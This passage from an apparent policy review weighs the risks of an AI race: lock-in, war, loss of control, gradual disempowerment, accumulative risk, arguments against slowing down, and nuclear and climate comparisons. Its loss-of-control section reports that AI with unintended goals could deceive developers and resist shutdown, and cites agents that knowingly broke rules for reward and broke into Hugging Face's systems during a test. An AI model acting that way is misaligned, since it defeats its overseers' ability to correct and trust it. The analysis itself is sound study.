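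They also argue that lock-in is likely in the long run. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it cannot leave, it will almost certainly end up in one eventually. At 0.2% a year, the chance would be 86% within a thousand years. But the yearly chance might fall towards zero, and the claim that nuclear deterrence is bound to fail has the same weakness. The argument also assumes that people can never leave such a state, which is the point in dispute.

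Nobody has observed an institution of this kind, so the case for it depends on AI being able to overcome every obstacle that has been identified. Holden Karnofsky had argued that this may be humanity's most important century, but in *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as a weak point of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". He had relied partly on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That work explains much of how lock-in could happen, but it gives little help in judging how likely it is.

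### Whether the winner needs a permanent lead

A temporary lead would be enough for lock-in if the leader used it to stop everyone else from catching up. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if AI keeps advancing without an agreement to slow down. At ten times the usual speed, a seven-month lead would be worth almost six years of ordinary progress. The follower would still reach the same level seven months later, unless the leader had disarmed it by then. Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents is therefore also an argument against worldwide lock-in by a single winner.

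A dictator who wanted to control only one country would need much less, because he would only have to outmatch domestic opponents, who have no nuclear weapons and may have no access to the best AI. Aschenbrenner wanted an American lead partly to prevent permanent totalitarian rule. Rendall and colleagues object that an American monopoly could help a dictator inside the United States.

Rivalry would give some protection in that case, because a foreign power could invade, shelter dissidents or offer a more attractive example. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's view that Soviet party members lost faith in their own system because they saw richer and happier societies abroad. A regime that ruled the whole world would face no such comparison, which is one reason some opponents of a slowdown consider central control the greater danger.

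But lock-in is possible even among rivals. Most of the world's powers could set up a lasting institution together, and Finnveden and colleagues think AI might make this easier by enforcing a compromise even if the parties didn't trust each other to keep it. Rivals could also become impossible to dislodge if technology came to favour defenders strongly enough, and each might then keep whatever territory and values it had at the time. Lock-in therefore doesn't require a lasting lead, although a single winner would still need to be dominant for long enough to disarm everyone else.

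### The triple risk

An attempt to become dominant might also start a war or produce an AI that no state controls. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published by Rendall and colleagues in October 2026, lists both of these risks along with losing the race. Rendall and colleagues address the United States in particular because they think it could talk China into a race that China has not yet joined.

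A race could cause a war in several ways. Governments might hand decisions about launching nuclear weapons to AI to react faster. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions, and weaker states that were losing ground might find the idea attractive. AI is also much harder to count than missiles or planes, so two rival states could each expect to win a war. And a state that saw its rival pulling ahead might attack before the gap became decisive.

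Rendall and colleagues have doubts about that last possibility. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to destroy a rival's programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. Still, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

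Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control potentially far worse. Developers reward an AI for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour in training, so the AI may end up with a goal they didn't intend. More power helps with almost any goal, so an AI with the wrong goals could have reason to deceive its developers and resist being switched off. Rendall and colleagues point to AI systems that already knowingly break rules to get a reward. In one of their examples, from July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

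If that happened with superintelligence, the AI could end up ruling the world that the racing states had hoped to rule. Finnveden and colleagues similarly think that if developers never solve the alignment problem, misaligned AI will probably rule in place of humans. The value of winning therefore depends heavily on whether the winner can control what it has built. Rendall and colleagues give no probability for any of the three risks, so a government cannot use their paper to judge whether losing the race is worse than running it. That judgment would also depend on how bad defeat would be.

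A belief that reduces one risk can also increase another. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction has little reason to start a war over it, but also little reason to keep it under control. Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing alignment research even with rivals, because no state wants another to lose control. They compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

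### How people could lose control without a winner

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could lose control of its future without a war, a coup or an AI that plots to take over. Economies, cultures and states now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy. But these systems also need human work and thought to function, and Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this need matters more, though it is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

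People earn wages and spend them, and companies decide what to produce based on that spending. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. If AI did most of the work, this loop would break. A company that required human approval for every important decision would lose business to faster competitors that didn't. Training a worker takes years, while a company can copy an AI for the cost of the computing power. Young people might also stop learning skills that they expected AI to replace, which would make companies even more dependent on AI.

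People might still become richer for a time. In one simple scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete, so rising wages today would be weak evidence against their argument. They also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people live comfortably but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

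Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which limits the harm it can do. That limit would weaken if AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what people read and watched. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users and journalists wrote about it, their writing entered the training data for later models, and other companies' models could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little damage, but it spread partly because machines could easily reproduce it.

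States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence helped make governments more responsive to their citizens. They also mention South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed after about two generations. A government that taxed AI companies and relied on AI police would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

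Each of these systems can currently correct the others. Voters can tax companies that replace workers, and public disapproval can restrain both companies and governments. But rich AI companies could use their money to influence policy and public opinion, and favourable laws would then make them richer. A government could use AI to shape what citizens believe, which would make it harder for them to organise. People who lost influence in one system would therefore be less able to defend themselves in the others.

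The competition in this account is mainly between users of AI, whereas the models in the previous section deal with its developers. A common rule that slowed three frontier labs would give people more time to adapt, but companies would still gain by replacing staff with models already on sale. Preventing this kind of disempowerment would therefore require limiting how organisations use AI, or preserving people's influence after AI has taken over their work.

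### Could people take their decisions back?

Kulveit and colleagues expect a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to ensure that its citizens are represented. They accept that people could stay wealthy for a time by owning shares in AI companies, or by voting for governments that taxed those companies and paid everyone an income. Critics can reply that people don't need to work to have influence, since democracies spend a great deal on pensioners, who do little paid work. But pensioners vote in a state that still depends on their working children, so their example doesn't show that rights would survive if the state no longer depended on anyone.

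Oil-rich countries are an imperfect test of this argument. Many governments that live on oil revenue are authoritarian, as it predicts. But Norway has remained a democracy, probably in part because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. If the same is true of AI, much depends on whether countries secure their citizens' rights and share of the wealth before AI makes those citizens' labour unnecessary. Norway also still needs its workers, so its example doesn't show what would happen if that need disappeared entirely.

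Another reply is that if everyone had a well-aligned AI adviser, the advisers would warn people about what was happening, and people could ask how to prevent it. Kulveit and colleagues answer that aligning each AI with its user's wishes isn't enough. A company's AI would serve the company, whose managers might see the danger and still automate because their competitors did. Racing labs don't slow down alone for the same reason. But AI advisers might help people negotiate and enforce agreements, as Finnveden and colleagues suggest AI could do for states. Whether AI would help coordination more than competition is probably the most important open question in the argument.

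Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment. The problem is therefore neglected, but people might still prevent it, because during the early stages they would have votes, property and useful skills, and they may well object when they start to lose them. The argument holds only if these early protests fail or come too late. Timing matters because a company can withdraw its AI within days if it still employs people who can do the work, but may be unable to if it dismissed them ten years earlier.

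### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) presents the hypothesis of accumulative AI risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with decisive risk, in which an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Accumulative risk also differs from gradual disempowerment, which might end in a quiet, prosperous world over which people had no say.

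She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls "the perfect storm MISTER", an acronym for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and eroded trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. By then, deepfakes have made public debate almost impossible, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs with separate technologies and currencies. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do. Regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

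The scenario shows how separate harms could make one another worse, but its trigger, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society. A better test of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis would be an attack that today's institutions could handle and those of 2040 could not. The scenario also doesn't explain why the survivors could never rebuild. She replies to this objection that the world is far more connected than any earlier civilisation, and cites the rapid global effects of COVID-19. The pandemic is evidence that disruption can spread quickly, but not that recovery is impossible. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, cite an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely unlikely.

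Kasirzadeh compares accumulative AI risk with climate change, in which emissions that each do very little together change the climate, perhaps irreversibly. The comparison fits how harm builds up through many people's ordinary decisions, but harm from AI is harder to measure. Scientists can measure the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, while manipulation, job losses and surveillance have no common unit. People can also repair a court system or win back public trust within a few years, whereas much of the carbon dioxide they emit stays in the air for centuries.

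Grey and Segerie use the same distinction but class value lock-in and the concentration of power as accumulative risks. A regime could entrench itself gradually, without a dramatic victory in a race. They also treat racing as amplifying every kind of AI risk, whether the risk comes from misuse, misaligned AI or the way society adopts AI.

### Damage is different from a constant hazard

Kasirzadeh hypothesizes that earlier harms make the next shock more dangerous, so the hazard itself rises. This differs from the statistical point that the risk from a constant hazard adds up over time, which holds even if society becomes no less resilient.

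If the annual risk of collapse stays at 0.1%, the cumulative risk over fifty years is 4.9%. If damage instead raises the annual risk by 5% of its value each year, the annual risk reaches 1.1% in the fiftieth year and the cumulative risk is about 19%. These numbers are hypothetical, and Kasirzadeh gives none, but they show why the remedies differ.

With a constant hazard, repairing society achieves nothing because there is no damage to repair. The risk falls only if the triggers become rarer or the period of danger becomes shorter. With a rising hazard, a single complete repair after twenty-five years would cut the cumulative risk from 19% to about 9%. Halving the hazard in all fifty years would do slightly less, cutting the risk to about 10%.

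Kasirzadeh also proposes different responses to the two kinds of risk. For decisive risks, she wants central control of advanced AI development, similar to the system that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants many bodies to watch different sectors and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for dangers to the whole banking system. Slowing frontier development could help with both, but it would not repair damage that existing AI had already done.

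### What would count against accumulation

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that accumulative risk is too complex to track or predict. She replies that this complexity makes her account more realistic and shows the need for better monitoring. Her reply is reasonable but incomplete. Her hypothesis can fit almost any series of bad news, so it needs to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. The absence of a collapse is not enough to refute it, because it predicts a late collapse.

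The risk depends crucially on whether damage builds up faster than people repair it. Suppose AI adds 2 points of damage each year, society repairs 10% of the existing damage each year, and collapse becomes likely only above 30 points. Damage then levels off at 20. If the repair rate falls to 5% from there, damage rises towards 40 and passes 30 after about fourteen years. If the repair rate stays at 10% but faster deployment doubles the new damage to 4 points a year, damage passes 30 after about seven years. Racing could plausibly both increase new damage, by bringing in systems faster, and slow repair, by giving people less time to learn how to deal with them.

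Recovery times would therefore be more informative than a count of AI incidents. Systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances. If damage were accumulating, recovery from similar cyberattacks, market crashes or disinformation campaigns should take longer as AI spread, and failures in one sector should more often cause failures in others. If recovery instead became faster and failures stayed local while AI use kept growing, that would be good evidence against the hypothesis. It would be much weaker evidence against gradual disempowerment, because a society run almost entirely by AI might recover from shocks very quickly.

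## The case against slowing the race

Someone can accept that racing makes a catastrophe more likely and still oppose a slowdown, because slowing down could also do harm. A rival might take the lead, people might die waiting for cures, and a government strong enough to stop AI development might abuse that strength. Some company leaders also think competition already gives them good reasons to be careful.

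### A rival would take the lead

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on the leading developers to slow down together, and Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis backed him. Donald Trump refused, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way (Associated Press, *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI*, 2026). Two weeks later, around the time of a summit with Xi Jinping, he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of a year or more (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

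In early 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, argued that if the United States hobbled itself with unnecessary rules, China would take advantage and win. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* also quotes Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, who told the White House that the American lead was narrow and that cutting regulation would help AI "built on democratic principles" prevail over AI built by the Chinese Communist Party. If Lehane is right, a slowdown could cause the lock-in that many of its supporters fear, under a less free government.

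Trump also says that winning would help deal with the dangers of AI. The best support for this is Aschenbrenner's argument about a healthy lead.

China's public statements give the argument some support. On 14 September its foreign ministry called the American debate "fear-mongering", and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) reports that people in China have seen the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to preserve the American lead. China updated its own AI safety framework the same day but has rejected any suggestion of slowing down, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Although Xi wants AI to stay "always under human control", as Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports, China probably wouldn't stop just because the United States did. It might still slow somewhat, because its developers learn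 so much from American models.

Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under Joe Biden, sees no contradiction between safety and trying hard to win the AI race. He told TIME that the point of winning is to have AI that "works for us rather than against us", which requires safety.

If the United States leads by a year, as Trump's own figures suggest, it could slow down for several months and still be ahead, although the usual estimate of six or seven months leaves much less room. The argument also counts mainly against slowing down alone, and Amodei had asked for negotiations with China as well. Trump said he saw no need to cooperate much, "because we're leading", according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). But if a country shouldn't negotiate when it is ahead and shouldn't slow down when it is behind, no lead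 would ever justify restraint. By November Trump had softened a little. He told NBC that he and Xi agreed on the value of at least minimal safeguards, which they had not defined, according to HuffPost Greece.

### Delay costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped write *Racing to the precipice*, has since calculated what people alive today would lose by waiting for superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. He therefore rejects the comparison with Russian roulette and instead compares developing superintelligence to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it.

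Suppose people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, their annual risk of death would fall to about 0.07%, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that it instead kills everyone at once. Launching it immediately increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which simplifies to x < 97%

The threshold is this high because the possible gain in years of life is so large. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

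People don't have to choose between now and never, however. They could wait while safety research reduces the risk. Each year of waiting exposes them to a 1 in 40 chance of dying first, but that costs them the long life only if the launch would have succeeded. With Bostrom's life expectancies and no discounting of later years, another year's delay is worthwhile as long as it cuts the risk x by more than about

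0.025 × (1 − x) − 0.0007

The small final term accounts for the years people live while they wait. Suppose launching today carries a 50% risk. If research lowers the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is after about nine and a half years, when the risk has fallen to 19%. If research lowers it by 50% a year, the best time is after less than five years, when the risk is 5%. At 1% a year, waiting reduces the risk so little that people should launch immediately. An early launch is therefore best when safety research is either very fast or very slow.

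In many of the cases Bostrom considers, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fast progress for perhaps another year. He also notes that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from speed and the least to lose.

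In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls this reasoning accelerationism and finds it "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. The label is only partly fair, because the argument includes a pause at the end. A more specific weakness is that the argument depends on AGI being the only way to live much longer. Bostrom accepts that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for AGI might make sense.

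The calculation also leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. In a preface to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk, and that the best date overall would depend on it. If humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years, a ten-year delay would lose one hundred-thousandth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by little more than 0.001 percentage points. But if other threats carried an existential hazard of 0.1% a year, the delay would need to lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point.

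### Delay costs growth

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares the risk of extinction with the benefits of getting richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines AI that raises economic growth to a rate g and carries an extinction risk δ for each year of use. If a year of life is worth v times what a person consumes in a year, a planner should use the AI for another year as long as

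δ × v ≤ g

The left side is the expected loss of life and the right side is the gain in consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the average American, because a typical estimate values a year of life at $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. Suppose AI raises growth to 10% a year. At an extinction risk of 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of consumption, so the AI is worth using. At 2% the loss is 12%, so the planner should stop at once. He says both risk figures are made up, but few people could claim to know which is closer to the truth.

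Even at a risk of 1% a year, the planner should eventually stop, because people value their lives more as they get richer. With growth of 10% a year, the time to stop is when v reaches 10. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, v reaches 10 only when people consume 55 times as much as today, which takes 40 years and carries a cumulative risk of 33%. If well-being instead has an upper limit, so that extra consumption soon adds very little, the planner may stop much earlier. In one such case, v = 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Here v reaches 10 when c is 1.57, after four and a half years and a cumulative risk of 4%.

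The same upper limit on well-being means that even infinite wealth would not justify a large gamble, though longer life might. In a second model, Jones calculates the largest one-time extinction risk a planner should accept in return for unlimited consumption. The table below gives his results with that upper limit.

| Weight on the future | AI leaves the death rate at 1% a year | AI halves the death rate |
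|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Much greater | 3.1% | 91.2% |

If AI doesn't extend life, caring more about the future makes the planner more cautious, because extinction would destroy more of what the planner values. As the weight on the future grows, the acceptable risk eventually falls to zero. If AI does extend life, caring more about the future makes the planner accept more risk. Deaths halve while births stay the same, so the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. That makes the future about eleven times as valuable, so a gamble with only a 9% chance of success roughly breaks even.

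Counting future generations therefore doesn't always favour caution, though the 91% depends heavily on that endless growth. When Jones fixes the number of births, so that doubling lifespans only doubles the population, the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. That high figure comes partly from treating a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and he admits that many would disagree.

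His basic model also leaves out the safety progress that could be made during a pause. Houlden (2024) includes it in *‘The AI Dilemma’* and finds, after correcting an error in 2025, that pausing is best in some cases. The case against delay is therefore strongest when safety researchers would learn very little from the extra time.

### Competing developers disperse power

Vice President JD Vance argued in Paris in 2025 that restricting AI would "unfairly benefit incumbents", as TIME reports. Sacks similarly thought Amodei's appeal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which established companies use regulation to keep out newer rivals. A licensing regime would go further, because whoever issued the licences could decide which companies may build frontier AI. An official could demand models loyal to himself and threaten to withdraw the licence of any company that refused.

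The US government already has some of this power. In June 2026 the White House used export control laws to ban two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared people could bypass the models' cybersecurity safeguards. The Straits Times notes that the White House had to use those laws because no AI-specific safety law existed.

Trump's objection to regulation conflicts with Sacks's. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that, if strongly enforced, would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Strict rules could ruin the leading companies or protect them from newcomers, but they are unlikely to do both. The outcome would depend on what the rules cost and who had to follow them. A limit on only the largest training runs would not affect most small companies, but it would restrict one that was about to reach the frontier.

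Bostrom raises a wider worry, that enforcing a pause would require a strong system of control and could push the world towards totalitarian rule. The system would probably have to become more intrusive the longer the pause lasted. Inspectors could watch a small number of large data centres for a year or two. But if hardware and algorithms kept improving, people might eventually be able to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers, and inspectors would then have to watch those too.

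The far end of this range is a single project, such as the Manhattan-style programme that the US congressional commission wanted. It could stop for safety checks without a domestic competitor overtaking it. Spies would also have fewer places to steal from. In most of the models described earlier, fewer racers meant a lower risk.

But a single national project would give its leaders, or the president they answered to, control of the most powerful technology in the country. Nobody outside the project would have comparable AI to detect hidden loyalties in its systems or resist a coup. A mistaken safety method would affect every system the project built. If the project were military, which Bostrom fears could result from a pause that exempts national security, it might be less open to democratic oversight and less competent at alignment. Foreign rivals would still be racing, possibly harder than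 before.

Suppose each developer of frontier AI has a 2% chance of trying to seize power. With a single project, nobody could stop the attempt, so the risk of a coup would be 2%. Three developers would make about three times as many attempts, so having three would be safer only if rivals stopped more than two-thirds of them. If rivals stopped nine in ten, the risk would fall to about 0.6%, but if they stopped only half, it would rise to about 3%.

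Rivals can't provide the same protection against accidents. An AI that escapes human control can harm everyone, whichever company built it, and its rivals might not have AI they could trust to fight it. Several developers are therefore better if the main danger is a person seizing power, but one is probably better if it is losing control of AI.

A slowdown doesn't require a single project, however, because a common rule could limit how fast several developers advance while leaving them independent. Someone would have to enforce the rule, so Sacks and Bostrom would have reason to ask who would do so and what else the enforcer could do. Open publication would also disperse power and, in Gan's ideal case, slow the race.

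### Customers, courts and reputation

In mid-September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and said Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). According to the Associated Press, Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang of Nvidia have played down fears of runaway AI and stressed each company's responsibility for its own products.

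Customers don't want software that leaks their data or attacks their systems, so a company with a reputation for safety should win business. Courts can also punish a careless company. Sacks told Amodei that Anthropic faced "massive product-liability exposure" if its products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack. He meant this as a criticism of Amodei's motives, but it also suggests a company can have selfish reasons to slow down.

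Wide use can also reveal faults while they are still easy to fix. Users of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, soon noticed that it made threats and claimed to have spied on employees, and Microsoft quickly restricted it. Connor Leahy, an AI researcher, asked TIME readers to consider the same kind of fault in a system that could hack vital infrastructure. Releasing such a system to find its faults could cause the catastrophe that early release is meant to prevent.

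Passing safety tests may also give little reassurance. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk would pass three tests in a row less than 1% of the time, but one with a 20% risk would pass all three about half the time, and one with a 10% risk 73% of the time. Such tests are good at identifying very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing fairly dangerous systems from safer ones. They help only if the developer is willing to delay when a system fails.

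Liability deters companies less as the possible harm grows. A company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, even if it causes $10 trillion of damage, so it has reason to count only a tenth of the harm. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to sue. Customers also have little reason to weigh the full harm, because someone who buys a coding assistant bears only a tiny part of the catastrophic risk and may reasonably choose a better or cheaper product over a safer one.

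Some models of the race leave customers out. In Gan's, serving them adds nothing to the prize the labs compete for. If customers strongly preferred the safest lab, a lab that moved too fast could lose the prize, and the race would be less dangerous than in Gan's model. But customers would need to know which lab was safest before anything went wrong.

The White House Accord includes controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg sees it as a starting point for industry-wide standards. Elon Musk calls it "grading each other's homework", though he thinks this is better than companies grading only their own. Audits would give customers better information if companies published the results.

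### What each argument assumes

The case for keeping ahead of a rival depends on the size of the danger and how the rival would respond. Suppose racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and slowing down alone would halve that risk but raise the rival's chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, from 10% to 40%. Slowing down would then make a catastrophe 10 percentage points less likely and a rival victory 28 points more likely. Racing would be better only if a rival victory were at least 36% as bad as a catastrophe. If the risk from racing were 2%, and slowing down still halved it, racing would be better even if a rival victory were only a little over 3% as bad.

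If the rival also slowed down and its chance of winning stayed at 10%, racing would be the worse choice at either level of risk, even if a rival victory were as bad as a catastrophe. Trump believes that the danger is small and that China will not slow down, the combination that most favours racing. His argument is much less convincing to someone who doubts either belief.

Bostrom's argument can hold even if the risk is very large, but it mostly leaves out competition between developers. Whoever reached AGI first would need to hold back a finished system for months or years, and a developer with a competitor a few weeks behind might be afraid to wait. He acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing and that people want different dates. Jones also assumes a single planner, and his advice changes from using AI for years to stopping immediately if the annual risk is 2% rather than 1%.

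Relying on several developers to check one another assumes that they are nearly equal, willing to resist a rival's attempt to take power, and not all dependent on the same government. It also assumes that an accident at any one of them is unlikely or survivable.

Relying on the market means assuming that small failures will come before fatal ones, and that careless rivals will lose customers before they win the race. A foreign developer might also be beyond the reach of American courts, and its own government might protect it.

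## The case for putting nuclear war and climate change first

Many people who distrust both the AI race and the warnings about it want governments to spend their limited money and attention on dangers that scientists can already describe step by step. Nuclear warheads and greenhouse gases exist in quantities that researchers can estimate, while nobody has built a superintelligence. Because this argument is about priorities, someone who accepts it might still favour slowing AI down, as long as that didn't take money or attention away from arms control or cutting emissions.

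### Warheads without a treaty

Nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear warheads between them in January 2026. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and that about 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bomber bases. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, nearly all of them American or Russian. Specialists can't be exact about these numbers. A parallel estimate by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) for the Federation of American Scientists gives the same total but 100 fewer deployed warheads.

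The total number of nuclear warheads in the world is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling warheads they had already retired. Kristensen and Korda expect new warheads to enter the world's stockpiles faster than old ones leave, perhaps soon. China's arsenal grew from about 600 to 620 warheads in 2025.

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. The treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and let each inspect the other's sites up to 18 times a year. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and the war in Ukraine disrupted them further, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026). Trump wants China to join a new agreement, but China refuses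 because its arsenal is much smaller.

On 19 November 2026, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should fight one. They promised to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

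Mistakes have also brought nuclear war closer than any government intended. In September 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight reflecting off clouds for five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided that it was a false alarm. In January 1995 Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile, and Boris Yeltsin opened the briefcase that lets a Russian president order a launch. These incidents show that warning systems fail, but people caught both failures, which is why experts can agree about what happened and still disagree about how close the world came to war.

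### Nuclear winter and famine

Hunger after a nuclear war could kill many more people than the explosions. The weapons would set cities on fire, and if the fires were intense enough, they would carry soot high into the atmosphere. Sunlight would heat the soot, making it rise into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The soot would block some sunlight for years, and crops would fail even in countries that had taken no part in the war.

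Xia, Robock and colleagues estimated the resulting famine in *Global food insecurity and famine* (2022), using models of the climate, crops and fisheries. The table gives four of their scenarios.

| Weapons exploded | Soot (million tonnes) | People killed directly | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 of 15 kilotons | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
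| 500 of 100 kilotons | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first scenario would fall well below the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, and the other three would exceed it. The first two are wars between India and Pakistan, which together have more than 300 warheads. Xia and colleagues are often quoted as warning that such a war could kill over two billion people, but that would take weapons more than twice as powerful as any that either country claims to have tested.

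The last scenario represents a war between the United States and Russia. The world has enough warheads for it, although many would probably be aimed at missile silos and bases, where there is less to burn. The estimates also assume that countries stop trading food and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. Both assumptions make the estimated famine worse, and the first is plausible after a nuclear war.

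The main scientific dispute is over how much soot would reach the stratosphere. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from 100 weapons of 15 kilotons each. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed low enough for rain to remove it within weeks, so the climate changed much less than in earlier studies. When they instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, their model produced about the same cooling as those studies had. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about the effects of soot that reaches the stratosphere.

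Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated an area with too little to burn. Wagman and colleagues (2020), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, found that soot from lightly built areas stayed low in their simulations, while soot from areas dense with fuel rose high enough to cool the climate. Smoke from forest fires in British Columbia in 2017 rose from about 12 to 23 kilometres as the sun heated it. This supports the theory of how soot rises but doesn't show how much soot a burning city would produce.

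The US National Academies reviewed this research for Congress in 2025 and found large gaps in knowledge at most stages between the explosions and the harvests. So although the mechanism is well understood, the death toll is uncertain, and a war between the United States and Russia could kill hundreds of millions of people or several billion.

### The harm from climate change so far

The world has warmed by about 1.4°C since pre-industrial times and will probably pass 1.5°C within a few years, according to Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*. On some small islands, "the collapse of habitability has already begun", according to a United Nations report quoted in Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares*. The 5 to 10 centimetres of sea-level rise expected by 2050 should double flooding across the Indian Ocean and the tropical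 Pacific.

Scientists can also estimate how many people climate change has killed. Vicedo-Cabrera and colleagues (2021) worked out how deaths rose with temperature in 732 places in 43 countries. They compared the temperatures of 1991 to 2018 with those that climate models give for a world without human emissions. The difference accounted for 37% of deaths from heat in those places. No comparable calculation exists for deaths from an AI takeover, because no takeover has happened.

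The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) projects 2.8°C of warming by 2100 under current policies. If countries fully delivered their national climate pledges, warming would fall to 2.6°C, and if they also met every net-zero target, to about 2.1°C, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). The outlook has worsened since 2025, partly because the United States left the Paris Agreement. But emissions growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026).

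### Likely warming and extreme warming

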